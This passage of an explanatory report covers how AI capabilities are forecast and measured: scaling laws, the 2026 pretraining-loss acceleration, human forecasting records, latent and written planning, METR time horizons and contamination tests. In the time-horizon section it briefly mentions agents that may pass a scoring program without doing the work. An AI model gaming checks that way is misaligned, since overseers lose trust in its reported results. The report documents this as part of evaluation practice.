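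The same averaging hides performance on particular tasks. Suppose two models predict ten tokens, and the tenth is the answer to a question. The first model has a loss of 0.5 on every token. The second has a loss of 0.1 on each of the first nine and 4.1 on the answer. Both average 0.5, but the first model assigns the right answer a probability of 61% and the second less than 2%.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the probabilities of individual tokens and from scores early in a training run. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the standard formula, which converts average loss into a score through an S-shaped curve. The researchers gave the formula the true future loss, so all of its error came from converting loss into a task score. That error was about four times as large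 on unfamiliar model families.

A second obstacle is that scores near zero show no trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studies Delphi, a series of open models whose scores on a set of school maths problems stay at the noise level until about 10^22 FLOP of training compute. The largest model, at 10^23 FLOP, gets 25.9% right. A standard curve fitted to all the smaller models predicted a score 12 percentage points too low.

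### Forecasts from models that already exist

To avoid the cost of training a series of models, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses test scores from about 100 public models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers, treated as measures of underlying abilities, can summarise most of the differences between them. The method assumes that each model family converts compute into these abilities at its own rate, and that success on a new task follows an S-shaped curve as the abilities grow. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted several supposedly emergent abilities in stronger ones, and scores on ordinary tests predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

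Those stronger models already existed, so the forecasts were made after the fact. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods of this type need either a family of models trained at several sizes or a broad population of models with scores well above zero. If no model can do the task yet, the second kind of data doesn't exist.

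*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute could do after good post-training. It uses scores from about 7,000 models on six tests. The "capability boundary" at each level of compute is the estimated score that 98% of models do not exceed. Using the highest score instead would let a few outliers set the curve. At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary is 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a maths test.

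To test whether the boundaries last, the team fitted them to open-weight models from one period and checked them against models from the next. If a boundary holds, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the gap between 98% and the actual share. On four of the six tests, the error stayed within two percentage points. That is good, although a two-point error can mean that twice as many models as expected score above the boundary, 4% instead of 2%. The main exception was maths, where the boundary kept rising and more new models than expected scored above the old one. Instruction-following tests showed the same problem to a lesser degree.

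Post-training probably explains the difference. Before post-training, models already scored close to the boundary on knowledge tests but far below it in maths, so better post-training had more room to improve maths scores. Code resembles maths in this respect because a computer can check the results. A boundary for hacking skill might therefore drift too, though Zhang and colleagues did not estimate one.

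The test was also easy, because each new period lasted only three months and the team compared models only within the range of compute that both periods shared. The boundaries held for new models of familiar sizes, but that is little evidence that they would hold for a model ten times larger than any before it.

### Forecasts from models that still fail

Other methods measure progress in models that cannot yet do the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned weak models on examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in smaller models, and the more examples are used, the smaller those models can be. The researchers measured this shift and used it to estimate where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tried this on four tests, including MMLU and the school maths problems. In some cases they correctly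 predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That is a fairly short range, since Chinchilla and PaLM, both from 2022, differed in compute by more than a factor of four.

Van Adrichem and colleagues got further by giving the models hints. They showed a model part of a worked solution, for instance with half the words blanked out, and found that accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more, even in models that scored near zero unaided. More help also had much the same effect as more compute. In its simplest form their formula is

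accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = aC + bH + c

where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a larger model working alone. Suppose a small model scores 12% with half the solution visible, and the fitted constants make that much help worth a thousandfold increase in compute. A model with a thousand times the compute should then score 12% with no help at all.

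In their best result, the researchers used Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of the 10^23 FLOP model to within 3 points. They used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger "teacher" model that has seen the solution influences each token. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the method requires worked solutions or a stronger model, and all three tests consist of questions with definite answers. The researchers expect hints to help with long agent tasks, but have not shown this.

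Patel and colleagues also start from a worked solution, but the model only has to read it. At each token they record, for example, how highly the model ranked the token the expert used, since a model that could not produce the crucial step may still assign it a high probability. They compared 18 reasoning models on six hard tests, using four tests to learn how to combine these measurements and the other two to check the result. The predicted ranking of the models had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real one (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text. That experiment only ranked existing models. In a separate experiment on training runs, measurements taken early on predicted scores after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods. But no single measurement worked well on every task, so a forecaster needs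 results from similar tasks to know which measurements to trust.

### The 2026 acceleration in pretraining loss

All these methods assume that the near future will resemble the recent past in some way. Yet even loss, the most predictable quantity in the field, began falling much faster early in 2026. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's perplexity measurements and proposed that developers use them as a shared measure of progress. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.) The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026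 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The differences in loss between models look small. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the probability the model assigns to the correct token typically rises from 37% to 47%.

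Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, L falls by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller instead of accelerating. The acceleration in OpenAI's chart doesn't prove that the power law has failed, because the chart shows dates and not compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wrote that he would love to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used much more compute, used it more efficiently or both. A forecast that extended the 2022–2025 line would have been badly wrong in any of these cases.

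gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a fairly mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years were the exception, and forecasters mistook one company's difficulties for a trend. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its set of unseen text is small.

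The bigger difficulty for forecasters is that loss and ability have not improved together. Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although post-training and reasoning improved OpenAI's models enormously. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

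Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, he estimated that models with equal loss still gain ability over time at about half the pace of the best open-weight models (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%). He got similar results whether he measured loss on code or on web text, which is some evidence that OpenAI's choice of code didn't distort its curve, though he had no access to OpenAI's models.

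In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a December METR note on why OpenAI's loss breaks its earlier trend while two general capability indices do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found that ability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. That acceleration did not appear in one of Epoch's four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Neither loss nor the capability indices alone would have shown both accelerations.

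### How well have people done?

Human forecasters can use evidence that no formula includes, such as a company's plans or a promising new training method, but their recent record is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of progress. The table shows some of the wrong predictions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems, LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming, and superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting political events.

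| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
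| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but he gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a maths problem by December 2027. He thinks he made two main mistakes. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is only two points, but it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, adding two points per period gives 10% three periods later, while doubling the odds of success each period, as an S-shaped curve would suggest, gives 25%.

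Some forecasts overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress, a figure they later revised to about 75%. According to Todd, company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, while most forecasters were right to expect little effect so far on employment or economic output. The misses in the table are also less independent than they look, because a single underestimate of general progress would cause most of them. They are good evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they will do so in the next.

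### From a trend to a task and a date

Even an accurate forecast of a model's average skill can leave it unclear whether the model could complete a whole intrusion. Suppose a forecaster expects next year's model to complete each step of a 32-step intrusion 95% of the time, and is right to within three points, about as close as the best Delphi result. Under the p^n formula, the model's chance of completing all 32 steps could be anywhere from 7% to 52%. A better harness would change that chance again, and none of these forecasting methods accounts for harnesses.

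Predicting when an ability will appear is even harder. Most of the methods give the compute or the loss at which it should appear, so estimating a date also requires guessing when a company will train such a model, and how well. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss on OpenAI's curve. Du and colleagues identified their loss thresholds only after testing the models. AISI has also had to revise its forecasts of hacking ability.

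The software maker can therefore plan on models being better at reading and attacking code next year than this year, and can put a rough range on the improvement. The range should allow for a change of pace like those of 2024 and 2026. Nobody can yet predict which kind of flaw models will learn to find next, or in which month they will learn to find it.

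## What is multi-step planning in an AI model, and how is it measured?

Planning means working out which actions will reach a goal and in what order to take them. When security agencies warn that frontier models can plan over many steps, they could mean any of three abilities, which researchers test separately. A model may choose a later word before it produces the words leading up to it, without any visible sign. A reasoning model may write out a plan before it answers. An agent may use tools to carry out a plan over dozens or hundreds of steps, and recover when something goes wrong. The warnings are mainly about agents, but agents also depend on the other two kinds of planning.

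### Planning inside the network

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise, which is a natural assumption because a language model produces one token at a time.

The numbers inside a network are hard to interpret because each neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts. So the team trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". Few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to a single recognisable concept, such as rabbits. The researchers could then trace which features influenced others and, eventually, the output. Since the second network is an imperfect copy, they checked their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

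Researchers gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which set up a comparison that could end in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the new line ended with the injected word. For example, after a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, steering at any token other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

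This is strong evidence that a model can plan ahead, but weak evidence about how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning than earlier work, and the rabbit features meet it. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

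Many earlier studies showed only that a researcher could predict a model's later output from its internal state. For example, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025) found that larger models encoded more about the structure and content of their upcoming answers than smaller models of the same family. Hanna and Ameisen object that a researcher could also predict later output from the internal state of a model that just outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which needs no plan.

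Researchers tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To choose "an" over the more common "a", a model must account for a word it has not yet produced. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Scores improved smoothly at the middle sizes, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases a model had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models already had parts of the mechanism, so the ability seems to have grown gradually, despite the word "emerges" in the paper's title.

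Couplets were harder for them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and the team could often switch its rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did little to prepare for it, so the model showed forward planning without much backward planning. *Where's the Plan?*, by Ma and Rui, found a similar gap across three model families. Ma and Rui could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in larger models, but only Google's Gemma-3-27B relied on it to produce the rhyme.

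The direct evidence therefore covers planning a few words ahead, mostly in models far smaller than frontier models. Frontier models may well plan further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next token even after a model has predicted the wrong one. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, so planning ahead should help more.

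Nobody has published a comparable study of the newest models, but there are rough measurements of how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra this way on 37 sets of questions. The model succeeded about half the time on problems that probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. Based on data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to take until the end of the decade to reach 30 minutes. The 15-to-40-minute estimate is imprecise because the model got at least 98% right on ten of the sets. It also covers all kinds of hidden reasoning, not just planning.

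### Plans on paper

Written plans are easier to study. Researchers often use formal puzzles in which a program can check every move. In the best known, Blocksworld, a robot hand can move only one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A. The hand must lift A, put it on the table, lift B and place it on A, in that order. Three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, so the puzzles quickly become too large to solve by trying every possibility.

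Early language models did badly on planning tests. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that GPT-4 solved only about a third of a standard set of small Blocksworld problems. When they replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged, it solved almost none. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the renamed ones, but only 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

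A year later the gap had narrowed again. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a planning competition as LAMA, a well-known conventional planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when the researchers disguised the names, but the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found for older models.

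*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) suggests that these puzzles measure two abilities. One is operational reasoning, roughly the ability to apply the rules of a problem correctly. The other is structural enumeration, the ability to search through many combinations of moves. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning but barely better at enumeration. On the study's scale, the effect of model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for enumeration. Giving models a scratchpad to write out their reasoning further improved their operational reasoning but lowered their enumeration score.

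Poor enumeration may not limit an agent much, because an agent that can write and run code can use a conventional program such as LAMA, which is good at this kind of search. The agent still has to describe the problem to the program correctly, which is closer to the ability that has been improving.

### Small gains at each step

A correct plan can still fail when a model carries it out. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing n of them is again p^n. The length at which it succeeds half the time is then

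n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 | 3% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 72% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 85% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 97% |

When p is close to 1, n is roughly 0.69 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues warned in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that scores on short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow even while the length of task models can complete grows exponentially.

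They also tested whether models can carry out a long task when they already have the plan. Each model received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the researchers named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning and almost no knowledge. Larger models still kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect at the start.

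However, the success rate per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their input already contained mistakes. The researchers showed this by inserting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, which made later turns less accurate. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. GPT-5, with reasoning, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

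### When a retry helps

The simple formula leaves out the retries that a good harness makes possible. Suppose a model completes a step 90% of the time, notices every failure and can retry once. If the two attempts are independent, both fail 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the success rate per step rises to 99%. The chance of finishing 32 steps then goes from 3% to 72%.

Much of that gain disappears if the model doesn't detect all of its failures. If it detects only half of them, the success rate per step is 94.5% and the chance of finishing is 16%. Tests are so valuable to a coding agent because they reveal failures early. In other kinds of work, a mistake may go undetected until much later.

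Attempts are often not independent either. If a model failed because it misunderstood the instructions, it will probably misunderstand them again. If it can't do one of 32 steps, retrying that step won't help. Some steps can't be retried at all, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

The formula is also too pessimistic in some ways, because real tasks often have several possible routes, and an agent that gets stuck can go back and try another. Claude Mythos finished the 32-step simulated intrusion in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Under the formula, this corresponds to a success rate of about 98.4% per step, but that figure includes both steps done correctly the first time and recoveries from mistakes.

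### METR's time horizon

Counting steps works for arithmetic and block-stacking problems, but repairing a program has no clear number of steps. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This is not how long the model works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

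METR first times how long people take to complete the tasks. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). METR leaves out the times of people who give up, submit a wrong answer or run out of time.

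METR then runs each agent six times on every task and scores the results automatically. Reviewers also check runs in which the agent may have passed the scoring program without doing the work. To turn the results into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(t)

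where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects the agent's skill, and β measures how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln(4), or about 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These two points imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. Extending the curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of around half a minute. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort it.

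### Does an agent have a half-life?

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve and found that it fitted METR's early data fairly well. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The agent's success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed number of minutes. This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. If it holds, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

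The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR's figure is 25 minutes. For an eight-hour task, it predicts a 9% chance of success, while METR's logistic curve through GPT-5's two published points predicts 26%. So GPT-5 seems to have done worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones.

This pattern would appear if tasks of the same length differed greatly in difficulty, and METR's data show that they do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures therefore came from tasks it failed on every attempt, rather than from chance errors partway through a task.

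This limits how much running an agent repeatedly can help. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task in that range, it would solve about 97% of the tasks within five attempts. If it always fails at a third of the tasks, it can't solve more than about 67%, however many attempts it gets.

### From two seconds to a working week

Time horizons have grown greatly. The table combines METR's measurements as reported in several sources. The earliest come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper on the subject, and the figures for the two Opus models come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

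| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about one working week |

METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the GPT-6 Astra figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's first paper put the doubling time at about seven months, and a later estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.2 months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and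 by a factor of ten if it doubles every 3.6 months.

On the simple step formula, a doubling every 3.6 months requires only that agents halve their failure rate per step in the same time.

### How wide are the error bars?

Time-horizon estimates have wide uncertainty intervals, especially for the best models. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the most recent pace of improvement, agents would take about 13 months to get from the bottom of that interval to the top.

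The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours in the set used for Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so these tasks could do little to distinguish it from a better model. When METR added Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

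Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added more long tasks to the test, but METR had timed people completing only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all 228 tasks had no valid human timing.

There were also few tasks in the middle of the range. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, one commenter pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. Longer tasks are presumably not easier, so this probably reflects the small number of tasks and how much they varied.

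METR's November update added much longer tasks, which addresses the most obvious of these complaints. The update can't fully solve the problem of timing those tasks, because having several experts each spend a week or more on the same task is slow and expensive.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty about human times affects the results. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

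The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. If METR overestimates every human time by 50%, every horizon is 50% too long, but the growth rate is unaffected. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks would distort the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times would understate the difficulty of the long tasks, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

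Nguyen and Fithian raise another difficulty with the trend. They estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and compared this with how long it took humans. Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal steps on METR's chart don't always represent equal gains in ability. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was probably easier to achieve than it looked.

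### Clean tasks and messy work

A more basic criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most real work, which depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and unstated standards. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

METR largely agrees. It compares the human times to those of a new employee or outside contractor with no background knowledge of the project, and says an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day's work. In its own studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automated tests. METR defends the measure by arguing that horizons for other kinds of work show similar exponential growth, though from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders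 of magnitude.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published on their employees' use of AI. He found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the METR horizons, Naam used estimates converted from models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index rather than direct measurements, so an error in the conversion would carry over into his result. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to ignore. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon on clean tasks would correspond to a little over an hour of ordinary work inside an AI company.

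The November update also tested judgement directly, using two tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers rated none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

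## How are complex logic and skilled coding told apart from recall?

A model can answer a hard question correctly because its training data contained the question and the answer. Researchers call this contamination. Pretraining data includes much of the public web, including exam papers, solved puzzles and many of the test sets used to score models, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model worked anything out. The distinction matters for security because the most valuable software flaws are ones that nobody has written about yet.

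Recall is a matter of degree, though. Reproducing a stored answer is not evidence of logic, but most of a competent programmer's ordinary work is applying familiar methods to new cases. A good test has to rule out stored answers while still counting the use of remembered methods as skill.

Test designers have four main remedies. They can write questions after a model's training data ends, alter well-known questions, generate puzzles of any chosen difficulty, or set problems whose answers a computer can check. Computer checking lets designers set problems that nobody has solved, so there is no answer to memorise, but checking alone doesn't prevent contamination.

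### New questions and altered ones

The simplest check is to compare models' scores on old and new editions of the same exam. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school maths competition, than on the 2024 edition. Human contestants did better in 2025, so the newer exam was probably not harder. The presence of the 2024 questions in the models' training data would explain the difference, but the researchers couldn't prove it.

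Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison within a single test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions, some of which asked which of four technical approaches would make a given advance possible. Four of the models had training data that ended partway through that period, and they scored 3 to 6 percentage points lower on advances after their cutoffs. GPT-5.4, for example, got about 83% right before its cutoff and 79% after it. Some of that gap may be due to recall, or the later advances may have been harder to guess, but either way the models kept most of their accuracy.

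Altering a question tests whether a model depends on its exact form. The disguised Blocksworld puzzles in the previous section changed the names but kept the logic. A trickier test keeps the wording of a famous riddle but changes the condition that matters, so that the textbook answer is wrong. Models still sometimes give the textbook answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to questions most people find easy. In 8% of these wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. About 9% of all answers were wrong, so this happened in fewer than 1 in 100 answers, though only some of the questions contained such a trap.

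### A logic puzzle with 216 possible answers

New questions go stale as soon as they enter the next model's training data. A program that generates puzzles avoids this, and it can also make them harder by degrees. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, did this with grid puzzles, of which their smallest examples are easy to solve by hand. In one, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in three houses in a row. Each has a different drink (milk, water or tea) and a different hobby (photography, cooking or gardening). There are six clues:

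- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so they can't be in the first house, and the last clue rules out the second. Eric is therefore in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold can't be in the first house, so he is the cook in the second, drinking water. That leaves Peter in the first house, drinking tea. The photographer is not in the first house, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

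Before reading the clues, a solver could arrange the three names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. The drinks and the hobbies can each be arranged in 6 ways too, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible arrangements. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible arrangements.

| Houses | Attributes | Possible arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 216 |
| 4 | 5 | about 8 million |
| 5 | 5 | about 25 billion |
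| 6 | 6 | about 1.4 × 10^17 |

A puzzle's size is only a rough guide to its difficulty, since the clues in the example lead straight to the answer without guessing. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted how often Z3, a conventional logic program, hit a contradiction and had to backtrack while solving each puzzle.

Their generator starts from a random solution and lists clues that are true of it. It then removes clues one at a time, as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. The team made 1,000 puzzles this way and gave credit only if a model filled in every cell correctly. The table shows the percentage solved, by the number of possible arrangements. Of the four models, only the first two are reasoning models.

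| Model | Under 1,000 | Up to a million | Up to 10 billion | Over 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

(The scores for o1 are the best of three runs, which flatters it slightly.)

Lin and colleagues call the decline a "curse of complexity". The length of the models' working is more telling about recall, because retrieving a stored answer wouldn't take longer for a more complex puzzle. An early version of o1 produced about ten times as much working as GPT-4o. It wrote roughly 400 tokens for each contradiction that Z3 encountered, up to about 20 contradictions, and the length levelled off above 30.

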